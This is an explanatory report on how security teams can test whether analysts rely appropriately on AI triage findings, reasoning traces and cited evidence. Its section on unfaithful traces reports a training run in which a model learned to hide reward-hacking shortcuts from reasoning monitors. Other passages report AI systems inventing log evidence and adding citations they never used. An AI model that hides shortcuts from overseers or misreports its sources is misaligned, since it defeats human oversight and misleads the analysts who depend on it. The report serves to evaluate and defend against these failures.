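An acceptance rate doesn't show whether the AI changed anyone's mind, since an analyst may accept a finding because they had already reached the same conclusion. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to judge each case before they see the AI's advice and again afterwards. This gives two measures:

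- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person kept the right answer.

In this invented example, an analyst judges 200 alerts, and the AI is right about 170 of them:

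| | Analyst right at first | Analyst wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 130 alerts | 40 alerts; the analyst switches on 24 |
| **AI wrong** | 20 alerts; the analyst keeps the right answer on 15 | 10 alerts |

The analyst's RAIR is 24 out of 40, or 60%, and their RSR is 15 out of 20, or 75%. If the analyst never changes a verdict that the AI agrees with, they accept 15 of the AI's 30 wrong findings. They switched from a correct verdict to the AI's wrong one in only five of these cases, and would have got the other ten wrong without the AI.

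Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that these cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI. Counting them as rejected advice probably inflated the 45% figure in the experiment with military cadets. But the ten shared mistakes still matter to a security team, because they include any intrusion that both the analyst and the AI cleared. The team has to count these mistakes separately.

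Calculating relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) requires people to give their first judgement on the same cases that the AI advises on. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 58 non-experts classified emails or network traffic, first alone and then with a language model, or in some cases the reverse. They saw different examples each time, so neither measure can be calculated from the results. The study found that people accepted definite-sounding answers more readily, whether or not they were correct.

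Asking analysts for an initial judgement may also change the reliance it is meant to measure. In a SOC, analysts often see the AI's finding first, and committing to an answer beforehand could make them more careful or more stubborn. Raees and Papangelis report that 20 of their 22 studies asked for a judgement first. They also list "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before accepting advice, among the methods that improved appropriate reliance. A team measured this way may therefore look better calibrated than it is in daily work. However, Fogliato and colleagues tried both orders and found no clear difference in accuracy.

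### How Microsoft's trial planted errors

Bono's phishing trial at Microsoft used a control group instead of initial judgements. Bono began with 93 emails, of which experts judged 11 malicious and 82 harmless. The AI agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono introduced errors to test the analysts by reversing the agent's verdict on ten malicious emails and five harmless ones. For example, a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 received an explanation the agent had written for a harmless email from Microsoft 365.

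Each queue of 25 emails contained four that the agent had correctly flagged, 19 that it had correctly cleared, and one planted error of each kind. The accuracy that Bono had stated to analysts, 80% for alarms and 95% for clearing verdicts, was therefore exact. Analysts couldn't go back to change an answer. The 167 analysts were in three groups:

- 56 analysts saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the five flagged emails first.
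- 59 analysts, the "Blind" group, saw emails in the same kind of order but with no mention of AI.
- 52 analysts, the control group, saw emails in random order with no mention of AI.

Analysts earned four points for identifying a malicious email and one point for identifying a harmless email. The highest payment, $85, went to those with the best combination of speed and accuracy.

The percentages below come from Bono. The paper doesn't report d-prime or response bias, so those rows are calculated from each group's pooled percentages. The control group never saw the agent's verdicts, so its figures measure how often it reached the same verdicts independently.

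| | Saw the agent's verdicts | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly cleared emails judged harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Wrongly cleared emails judged harmless | 46% | 17% |
| D-prime for cleared emails | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| Response bias for cleared emails | −0.49 | 0.28 |
| Correctly flagged emails judged malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Wrongly flagged emails judged malicious | 54% | 48% |
| D-prime for flagged emails | 1.07 | 0.97 |
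| Response bias for flagged emails | −0.64 | −0.43 |

Analysts who saw the agent's clearing verdicts were much more willing to call an email harmless, but apparently no better at telling harmless emails from malicious ones. The evidence is too weak to say they were worse. Each analyst saw only one wrongly cleared email, so the rates for those emails are based on 56 and 52 answers, and a difference of 0.16 in d-prime could easily be due to chance. Pooling analysts with different thresholds also usually makes d-prime look lower than it is for a typical analyst.

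When nobody recorded an initial judgement, Berger and colleagues estimate how often advice changes minds by using the control group to estimate how many people would have disagreed with the AI. On correctly cleared emails, 35% of the control group's answers disagreed with the agent, compared with 14% among analysts who saw its verdicts. This suggests that the verdicts changed 21 of every 35 answers that would have disagreed, or 60%. On wrongly cleared emails, disagreement fell from 83% to 54%, which suggests that the verdicts changed about 35%. This seems at first to favour the analysts, because the share was higher when the agent was right.

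Under the signal detection model, the control group would have shown nearly the same pattern, 60% and 27%, just by lowering its threshold for calling an email harmless, so the pattern may not mean that the analysts could tell when to believe the agent. A lower threshold changes the most answers among emails that were already close to it, and more of the harmless emails are close.

### Did the analysts rubber-stamp the agent's verdicts?

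Bono writes in the abstract that analysts were not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's *malicious* verdicts. In the discussion, Bono drops the word "malicious" and writes that analysts don't simply rubber-stamp the agent's verdicts, but adds that they were less diligent about emails the agent had cleared.

The data for malicious verdicts fit the claim, but the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Analysts who saw the agent's alarms were only six percentage points more likely than the control group to agree with them, whether the alarms were right or wrong, and both differences could be due to chance. For wrong alarms, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 points less agreement to 25 points more, so analysts might have deferred to alarms almost as much as to clearing verdicts.

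The broader claim doesn't hold for clearing verdicts, because analysts who saw them missed the planted error much more often than other analysts. More than half of them still caught it, though none would have if they had accepted every verdict unread.

Whether the analysts who saw the verdicts deferred to them too much depends on how harmful a missed attack is. Under the trial's scoring, these analysts would have earned about 18.5 points on the 20 cleared emails in a queue, compared with about 15.7 for the control group. Someone who accepted every clearing verdict would have earned 19. By the standard of Guo and colleagues, the analysts may therefore have deferred too little. But the control group would have scored higher if catching a malicious email were worth more than about 14 times as much as correctly clearing a harmless one.

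Apart from any fatigue, the order of the emails may also have contributed to the gap between 46% and 17%, because a long run of harmless emails could make anyone more likely to call the next one harmless. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, so its answers would show how much of the gap came from order alone. Bono uses this group to work out where the productivity gains came from, but doesn't report how often the group misjudged the planted errors.

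The order of the emails also makes Bono's timing result harder to interpret. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts spent 53% longer on each malicious email than the control group did. Bono interprets this as analysts using the agent to direct their own investigation, but they may also have spent longer because most of their malicious emails came at the start of the queue, when they were freshest and still learning the task.

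The table of these times also has inconsistent units. It lists 2.8 seconds for a malicious email and 1.8 seconds for a harmless one, which is hardly long enough to open a folder of evidence, and 50.5 seconds for the whole set. The figures make sense as minutes, because five emails at 2.8 minutes and 20 at 1.8 minutes take 50 minutes. The mistake doesn't affect the 53% figure.

Bono's headline result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails *per minute*. Most of this gain comes from assuming that the team closes cleared emails without reading them. Microsoft's product announcement omits the time element, claiming that the agent "identified 6.5X more malicious alerts". A 6.5-fold increase in the total would have been impossible in the trial, because the control group already found about 80% of the malicious emails. According to Microsoft's documentation page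 *Security Alert Triage Agent*, the agent has been renamed and also handles some identity and cloud alerts in preview. The trial covered only phishing, so it provides no evidence about how analysts treat the agent's verdicts on these other alerts.

### A minimum protocol for a team

A team can combine these methods in a small test of its own:

1. Choose one type of alert and collect past cases for which a reference standard has established the truth.
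2. Give the same cases, in the same order, to one group of analysts with AI findings and another without.
3. Ask everyone for a verdict on each case and the probability that it is right. Then show the AI's finding to the first group, ask the second group simply to look again, and record everyone's final verdict and the probability they now give it.
4. Include wrong clearing verdicts and wrong alarms, using real mistakes by the AI where possible and planting others where there are too few.
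5. Report the results for clearing verdicts and alarms separately, with both acceptance rates, RAIR, RSR and the number of mistakes that the analyst and the AI shared.

The second look without AI matters because people sometimes change an answer when they are simply asked again. If the team normally sees the AI's finding first, it should also run some cases in that order to check whether judging first changes how analysts behave.

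Bono's results and the experiment by Inkpen and colleagues both show why the team should separate the types of verdict. Inkpen's participants judged whether blood vessels in video clips were flowing or stalled, with help from one of three simulated AIs that had the same overall accuracy but made different mixes of errors. The participants were better at recognising flowing vessels, so they could more easily reject false alarms about stalled ones. They therefore benefited from an AI that raised more false alarms but seldom missed a stalled vessel.

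Planted errors should resemble the AI's real mistakes. If they are too crude, analysts will catch them easily and look better calibrated than they are. The team should plant errors only in copies of past cases, since wrongly clearing a live alert could leave a real attacker undisturbed. It should also tell analysts beforehand that some findings will be wrong, and tell them afterwards which ones were.

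Planting more errors than the AI normally makes lowers its reliability during the test, and analysts who notice may rightly trust it less. Keeping the error rate realistic, however, makes the test long. If 5% of clearing verdicts are wrong, an analyst has to judge 200 of them to see ten errors. At two minutes each, that takes nearly seven hours, not counting time for a second verdict. Six analysts would then provide 60 answers on wrong clearing verdicts. If they accepted 30% of these, the 95% confidence interval would be about 19% to 43% if the answers were independent, and somewhat wider in practice because they come from only six people.

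To save time, Schemmer and colleagues tested participants on a sample with more AI errors than usual. Their AI was right about 86% of hotel reviews, but they selected 16 reviews for each participant so that it was wrong about half of them. A security team that does the same will learn more quickly whether its analysts can spot a wrong finding, but it will learn less about whether their trust matches the system's reliability in daily use.

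## Judging a finding by the reasoning shown with it

A test like that tells a team how its analysts treat an AI system's findings in general. An analyst with one finding on the screen still has to decide whether to believe it, and often the only help at hand is the visible reasoning that comes with it. This can take several forms, and an analyst can test more in some than in others. For the laptop in the accounts department, they might look like this:

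| Form | What the analyst sees | What the analyst can test |
|---|---|---|
| Summary written afterwards | "The laptop contacted a known malicious domain, which indicates an infection" | Whether the connection and the rating are real |
| Step-by-step trace | Each search, what it returned and what the AI system concluded from it | Each search, and whether each conclusion follows |
| Confidence figure | "92% likely to be a real intrusion" | Nothing about this alert on its own |
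| What would change the verdict | "If a mail filter opened the link, this alert is harmless" | Whether a mail filter opened the link |

A summary is quick to read, but it can leave out failed searches or evidence against the finding. A full trace includes more of these details, although analysts may see full traces less often than they think. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) write in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary of the model's trace instead of the trace itself.

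A counterfactual explanation states what would change the verdict. The one in the table is useful because it names something the analyst can look up. "If the domain were not on the malicious list, this alert would be harmless" is also a counterfactual, but it only describes the AI system's rule, and the analyst already knows the domain is on the list.

### An experiment with security alerts

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four styles of explanation on simulated alerts. Rajhans works at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products. Twelve of the participants were security analysts and twelve were graduate students with a background in IT security. Each participant classified 16 alerts, four with each style, as real threats, benign anomalies or false positives. Two senior analysts had decided the correct answers beforehand.

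One style was a confidence display, and another was a written rationale of two or three sentences. The counterfactual style included sliders for trying out changes to the alert. The hybrid showed a confidence bar and let participants open a rationale beneath it.

| | Confidence | Rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
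| Self-rated workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Self-rated trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| First answer changed | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

The hybrid did best, though its lead over the counterfactual style was not statistically significant. The experiment can't show whether any of these styles is better than no explanation, because participants always saw an explanation. Rajhans also doesn't report how often the AI's recommendations were right. If most were right, a style could have raised accuracy just by making people more likely to follow them.

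Rajhans calls the trust score "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire and measures only how much trust participants reported. The paper also describes the hybrid's 23% as "justified" reversals, although its definition covers any change of answer, including from right to wrong.

Rajhans warns that the sample is small, and the statistics give another reason for caution. The main significance test implies that participants' scores typically differed by only about nine percentage points from what their overall ability and the style would predict. But with four alerts per style, a score can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and chance alone would normally produce more than twice that much variation.

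Participants read the rationales quickly, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Forty-two percent of participants said they glanced at the confidence display but rarely inspected the details. Participants spent the longest examining the counterfactuals, an average of 7.2 seconds per alert, and rated them the most demanding.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Experiments outside security have measured separately how explanations affect people's responses to correct and incorrect advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. They chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. It was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. In many earlier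 studies, the AI had been much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made them follow it would have improved their results.

Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases for the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% with an explanation as well. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

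On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Better-written explanations are unlikely to solve this, because a person had prepared the arguments for the logic questions, including a plausible one for every wrong choice, and people found those persuasive too.

The book reviews were an exception, where explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Without help, most people could correctly judge the reviews that the AI got wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that these obvious mistakes taught participants to rely on the AI less.

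*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations often fail because checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task. In five experiments with 731 participants in total, people had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. An AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an exit and highlighted a path to it from the start as its explanation. Whenever the suggested exit was wrong, the path went through a wall.

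In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, seeing the path did not clearly change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In mazes of 50 by 50, which take much longer to solve by hand, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits. The benefit disappeared when the researchers wrote the path in words ("left, up, right" and so on), which is much harder to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit.

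These results are compatible with those of Bansal and colleagues, because weighing an argument about a logic question takes nearly as much thought as answering it, whereas checking a line drawn through a large maze is far easier than solving the maze. But explanations had an advantage in the maze experiments, since every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. A wrong security finding may have no visible flaw, because the facts in it can all be true.

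Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make the general claim that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They list 29 results from earlier studies and check whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone. They judged that 24 of the explanations didn't allow verification. Of these, 21 produced no such gain, and in the other three cases, people achieved it without the explanation too. The remaining five explanations allowed verification, and all produced the gain. However, Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results were known, so this supports their theory less strongly than a successful prediction would.

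A good explanation is like the solution to a problem that is slow to solve but quick to check. A valid path through a maze proves that there is a way out, but an invalid path doesn't prove that there is none, since another path may exist. Security findings have a similar asymmetry. Suppose an alarm suggests that a malicious link infected a laptop. A record of malware running on the laptop would confirm the alarm, but no single record can show that the laptop is clean. If the AI dismisses the alarm, an analyst can check that verdict more easily when it gives a specific harmless cause, such as a mail filter that opened the link at 09:14. Even if that cause is confirmed, the laptop could still have a different infection.

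Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, it matters less whether an explanation reflects how the AI reached its answer. An AI system could give a false account of its reasoning and still point the analyst to a log entry that proves the intrusion. But when the evidence can't settle the question, the analyst has to take some of the reasoning on trust.

The overall findings have changed little since these papers appeared. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, summarises controlled experiments as showing that explanations can increase reliance without improving decisions.

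### What readers miss in a reasoning trace

A language model's trace is longer than the explanations in most of those experiments and reads more like a person working through a problem. Palod and colleagues tested whether these qualities help. They gave each of 125 people eight hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants had finished secondary school but could seldom solve the problems themselves, so most had to rely on what the AI showed them.

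The table gives the percentage of answers that each group accepted. D-prime, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, is calculated here from those percentages.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | D-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
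| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

In the abstract, Palod and colleagues write that traces made people accept answers whether or not they were right, and that only arguments on both sides helped people tell the difference. Their figures are more favourable to traces. People who saw a trace accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. They also had about the same d-prime, a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, as people who saw arguments on both sides. But each percentage comes from only about 100 answers, so chance could explain most of the differences between the groups, including the lower acceptance of wrong answers among people who saw both sides.

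Participants were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. In 83% of cases, they said the argument for the answer helped them understand how the AI had reached it, compared with 57% for the full trace. Yet the answers came from DeepSeek R1, and the researchers had asked a different model, DeepSeek V3, to argue for them. When participants found a trace helpful, they judged the answer correct 87% of the time, but only 56% of their judgements were right, compared with 67% when they found it unhelpful.

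*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested which flaws readers notice in an AI's reasoning. Each of the 800 online participants saw a picture, a short description of a situation, and an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, with its reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and planted a single flaw in the rest. When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, participants said yes for 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of missing steps. They also said yes for 16% of the sound reasoning. Participants who missed a flaw trusted the AI about as much as those who had read sound reasoning.

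In the laptop report, the trace might contradict itself by putting the connection at 09:14 in one step and 09:41 in another, which an analyst can catch by reading closely. It might include an invented log entry, which the analyst can catch by opening the log. It might also leave out a step, such as checking whether the laptop held that network address at the time. The analyst can catch that only if they know the check was needed.

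Missing steps were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined reasoning that six AI models had written without any planted errors. A second AI system may not catch them either. When asked to find the planted flaws, the same six models caught 70–94% of contradictions but only 30–68% of missing steps.

In a separate test, the share of missing steps an AI checker found depended heavily on its instructions. It found 31% when asked generally to look for errors, 79% when given a list of error types, and 90% when asked specifically about missing steps. However, when asked specifically about missing steps, it also flagged half of the sound reasoning.

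Security analysts may do better than Park's participants because they know what an investigation should include, or worse because nobody in a SOC asks them after each alert whether the reasoning contained an error.

### Length, tone and stated confidence

The wording of reasoning also affects how closely people examine it. Park and colleagues varied the tone, and participants reported errors in 50% of cases when the wording was cautious and 41% when it was confident. Participants' trust in the AI hardly changed, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the effect. The non-experts studied by Tariq and colleagues, who accepted definite-sounding answers more readily, may also have been reacting to tone.

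*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer. This internal confidence gives some indication of whether the answer is right, but users normally see only the text. In the experiments, 301 participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

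One group of 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. They tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, and their judgments separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. The other 179 people read explanations in one of three lengths and with one of three levels of certainty. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the models' internal confidence, people estimated accuracy better and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

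These models are now old, and the researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models answered only 50–63% of them correctly. People may have overestimated the models partly because they were used to better performance.

The effect of length still matters in a SOC because an AI system can write three pages about the laptop as easily as three lines. The extra pages are useful only if they contain something to check. A confidence figure in the text also needs testing. Steyvers and colleagues cite research in which models' stated confidence was less accurate than their internal probabilities. If the "92%" in the laptop report is only the model's stated confidence, a team should compare it with how often such findings prove right before using it to close alerts.

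### When the trace leaves out the real reason

A trace can contain no errors and still omit what produced the verdict. Suppose another analyst has written "probably harmless" in the laptop's ticket, and the AI system clears the alert because of that note. Its trace mentions only technical reasons, all of them true. The analyst who reads the trace will think the AI system independently confirmed the colleague's opinion, when it only repeated it.

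Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes tests of faithfulness, and Palod and colleagues cite it as evidence that models don't always follow the reasoning they display.

A security team can run a simple test by giving the AI system the same alerts with and without such a note. If the note often changes the verdict but the traces don't mention it, the traces are leaving out something that matters. The team should run each version several times, because a model can give different answers to the same alert.

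Training can make reasoning traces less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task properly. For example, a programming model might write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

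Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that the model didn't mention 11.2% of the shortcuts it took at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to about 46. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Google gives the result as an example of why it avoids penalising what a model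 writes in its reasoning.

The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so 36.4% is not an estimate for Gemini 4 Argon or for any security product. At the end of the run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. Reading a trace can therefore reveal problems, but finding none is only weak evidence that there were none. For example, an AI system investigating the laptop might search one hour of logs instead of a full day and write only that it found no other suspicious connections.

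### Which steps an analyst can check

An analyst can check a trace's claims about the network against records that the AI system didn't write, but has no such records for checking the trace's claims about the AI system's own thinking.

| Step in the trace | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The laptop contacted the domain at 09:14 | Open the original log entry |
| The laptop held that network address at 09:14 | Open the record of address assignments |
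| The reputation service lists the domain as malicious | Look up the domain |
| There were no other suspicious connections | Repeat the search, and confirm that it covered the right machine and period |
| Malware opened the connection | Find out which program opened it, if the laptop records this |
| The domain's rating was the main reason for the verdict | Run the AI system again without the rating, which gives only indirect evidence |
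| The verdict is 92% likely to be right | Compare many findings that have similar figures with the truth |

Searches that found nothing deserve particular care, since GPT-4.1 often dismissed real attacks after such searches in the tests by Tsegai and colleagues. If the product automatically logs the searches it ran, that log is better evidence than the model's description of them.

An analyst can check an inference by asking what the records would look like if it were false. Malware and a mail filter would both produce the connection at 09:14, so the log entry doesn't show which one did, but a record of which program opened the connection could. If the laptop keeps no such record, the analyst has to judge which explanation is more likely, even if the AI provides a more detailed reasoning trace.

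None of these checks will find a step that is missing from the trace. To catch missing steps, a team can list the questions that any investigation of a given type of alert should answer. For a malicious-domain alert, these might include which machine held the address, which program opened the connection and what the machine did in the following hour. The analyst can then compare the trace with the list and look up whatever is missing. Park and colleagues tried specific prompts of this kind only on AI checkers, so it is unknown how much a list would help analysts.

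## Checking citations and attached evidence

AI systems often attach evidence to a finding, such as links, log extracts or screenshots, so that the analyst can check it without repeating the whole investigation. An analyst can test this evidence with five questions, starting with the quickest to answer. For the laptop report, they are:

1. Does the source exist? The link to the domain's rating should open, and the log should contain the entry that the report cites.
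2. Did the AI system retrieve it? The product's record of its searches should include a lookup of the domain.
3. Does the source support the claim? The domain's rating should be "malicious", not "unrated" or "newly registered".
4. Does it concern this laptop? The laptop should have held that network address at 09:14.
5. Does the verdict follow? The evidence should favour malware over a mail filter that opened the link.

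Opening a link shows only whether it works, and AI systems are much better at providing working links than at citing pages that support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research questions on the web and write reports with citations. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 94–100% of the links worked and 81–96% led to a page on the right topic, but the cited page supported only 39–77% of the claims.

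An unsupported claim may still be true. Another AI model judged the claims, and it marked a claim unsupported if the cited page didn't mention it or left it uncertain. The researchers also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, which may have been more than the citation was meant to cover.

Onweller and colleagues found that citations got worse when models did more research. When they raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages, so a reader who only opened them wouldn't have noticed the decline.

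### Whether the source exists and the system used it

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten older models and research agents. Depending on the model, 5–18% of the links were dead. To distinguish invented links from pages that had once existed, the researchers looked for each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and counted it as invented if the archive had no copy. By this measure, 3–13% of all links were invented, though some of these may have been real pages that the archive never saved.

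Dead links are fairly easy to prevent. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a small program for testing their own links, confirmed dead links fell below 1%, though the program couldn't classify another 10–20%.

If an analyst can't find a log entry that a report cites, the AI system may have invented it, or the SOC may have deleted it on schedule. The analyst has no public archive of the SOC's logs to check.

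The AI companion that Banstola and colleagues studied invented a piece of evidence. An alert had fired because a computer contacted a web address in the style of a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes an internal machine reachable from the internet. These addresses begin with four common words joined by hyphens. The companion's draft named a specific one as suspicious, but that address appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. An analyst caught the error by asking where the address had come from.

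Searching the alert and the tool output for the exact address would also have exposed it. The researchers found no other invented evidence in the 108 tickets. But they recorded an analyst asking the companion to explain its method or source on only one ticket, so analysts could easily have left a second invention unchallenged.

An AI system can also cite a real source that supports its claim without having used that source. To test for this, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, gave six small language models questions along with passages that contained the answers. They then replaced a fact in the passages, such as a date, with a false one and asked again. A model that still gave the original answer had answered from memory.

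This happened with 1.2–15.7% of the testable claims, depending on the model. The rate also depended on how implausible the false date was. For one model, it rose from 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by two to five years to 16.3% when they moved them by more than a century. The four larger models cited passages about as readily when they answered from memory as when they used the passages.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that when models answered questions based on Wikipedia, they added roughly one in seven citations after writing the answer, citing a passage that looked close enough. Reading the cited passage won't reveal this, because a model that answers from memory can still pick a passage that agrees with its answer.

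This may do little harm when the answer is a date in an encyclopaedia, but a domain's rating can change overnight, and a model's memory may hold last year's rating. A claim that a search found nothing has no source to open, so the product's automatic record of searches matters even more for such claims.

### Whether the source supports the claim and concerns this machine

*CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), a test of AI on threat research, includes an example in which a model mistook a real commit ID, which identifies a change to a program's code, for the hash of a malicious file. A hash is a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Commit IDs and file hashes look alike because both are long strings of letters and digits. Adding this commit ID to a security team's blocklist would not block any files.

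A source can even contain the right words without supporting the claim. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of AI-written legal research, describes a report that cited a real Chinese judgment as evidence that the court had treated a property arrangement as a gift contract. The judgment did contain the phrase "gift contract dispute", but as a label for the type of case, not as the court's conclusion. It is easy to make the same mistake with security alerts. The title "Password stealer activity" describes what the alert's rule is designed to detect, which may not be what happened.

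Evidence can also be genuine and accurate but concern something else. When the companion wrongly reported password-stealing malware on a Windows computer, its alert linked to a genuine record of real malware on VirusTotal, a service that collects analyses of suspicious files. The companion had looked up the record, and an analyst who opened the link would have found it. To catch the error, the analyst had to ask what connected the file to the computer.

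The AI system can't always reach the records needed to answer this question. On 12 of the 108 tickets, the companion's tools failed to identify the device, the user or the content of the traffic, and analysts found the missing information manually. For a software flaw, the equivalent question is whether the organisation runs the affected version and whether its programs ever use the flawed code.

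Even when the evidence is accurate and relevant, people can disagree about the verdict. On five tickets, the companion and the analysts disagreed about how much an IP address's clean reputation should count against a rule that had matched malicious traffic. In four of them, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, which came from large cloud providers. The companion called it malicious, and the analysts closed the tickets as benign. Both could have been right, since a blocked attack is malicious in intent but does no damage. A clear definition of "benign" might settle a disagreement like this, but more evidence wouldn't.

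### What each kind of evidence proves

The table ranks five kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence in the report | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prose claim | Nothing on its own | Whether the AI system looked at anything |
| Link | That the source exists, once the analyst opens it | Whether the AI system used it and whether it supports the claim |
| Raw log text | What the software recorded, if the text matches the original | Whether the AI system copied it correctly, left out nearby entries, or drew the right conclusion |
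| Screenshot captured by a tool | That the tool opened the page, and what the page showed at the time | Whether it was the right page and whether the information on it is correct |
| Working proof of concept | That the flaw exists in the version tested | Whether an attacker could reach the flaw or gain anything from it |

The ranking of evidence types depends partly on who collected the evidence. Log text quoted in a finding ranks below a screenshot because a language model may have retyped it and changed a digit. An analyst who opens the log directly has better evidence than a screenshot, because they can also see the surrounding entries. A proof of concept is useful only for some findings, since it can show that a program has a flaw but not that someone broke into a particular laptop.

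Requiring exact quotation can make log text more reliable. *Holmes* (2026) describes an AI agent that investigates attacks designed to overwhelm a network with traffic. Each item of key evidence in its output must include text copied exactly from the evidence its tools collected. Ordinary software can then search for the quotation and reject the item if it isn't there. This check could have caught the invented tunnel address, but not the malware report, because the malware's hash was in the alert.

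A screenshot is hard for a text-only language model to fake, because separate software opens the page and captures the image. The screenshot also preserves a rating that may change later. But the model usually chooses what to look up, so a genuine screenshot may show the wrong hour of a log or another machine's record.

### Proofs of concept

*Ulysses* (2026), which describes a system that generates web exploits, calls proof of exploitability the strongest evidence of a software flaw. It also reports that GitHub revised its bug bounty programme in May 2026 to encourage proofs of concept that demonstrate a real threat.

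*Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes proofs of concept for bugs reported by Sashiko, Google's AI reviewer for the Linux kernel. The system produced one for 49 of 100 recent reports. Linux maintainers confirmed 69.4% of the reports that came with a proof of concept, compared with 9.3% of Sashiko's ordinary text reports.

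The 49 reports with a proof of concept were probably better than average to begin with, because the system can more easily write one when the bug is real. The result therefore doesn't show that adding a proof of concept makes maintainers seven times as likely to accept a report. To measure the effect on maintainers, researchers would have to withhold the proof of concept from a random half of the reports that had one.

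The 9.3% also isn't the share of text reports that are correct. Maintainers reply to only 21.2% of Sashiko's emails. Wu and colleagues cite an evaluation of 48 discussions in which 16 of the AI's reviews were judged incorrect. This suggests that most of the text reports are right and that many go unconfirmed because nobody has time to investigate them.

A missing proof of concept is only weak evidence that a bug isn't real. On two sets of known bugs, the system produced proofs of concept for 68% and 60%. At those rates, a team that discarded every report without one would lose 32% to 40% of the real bugs.

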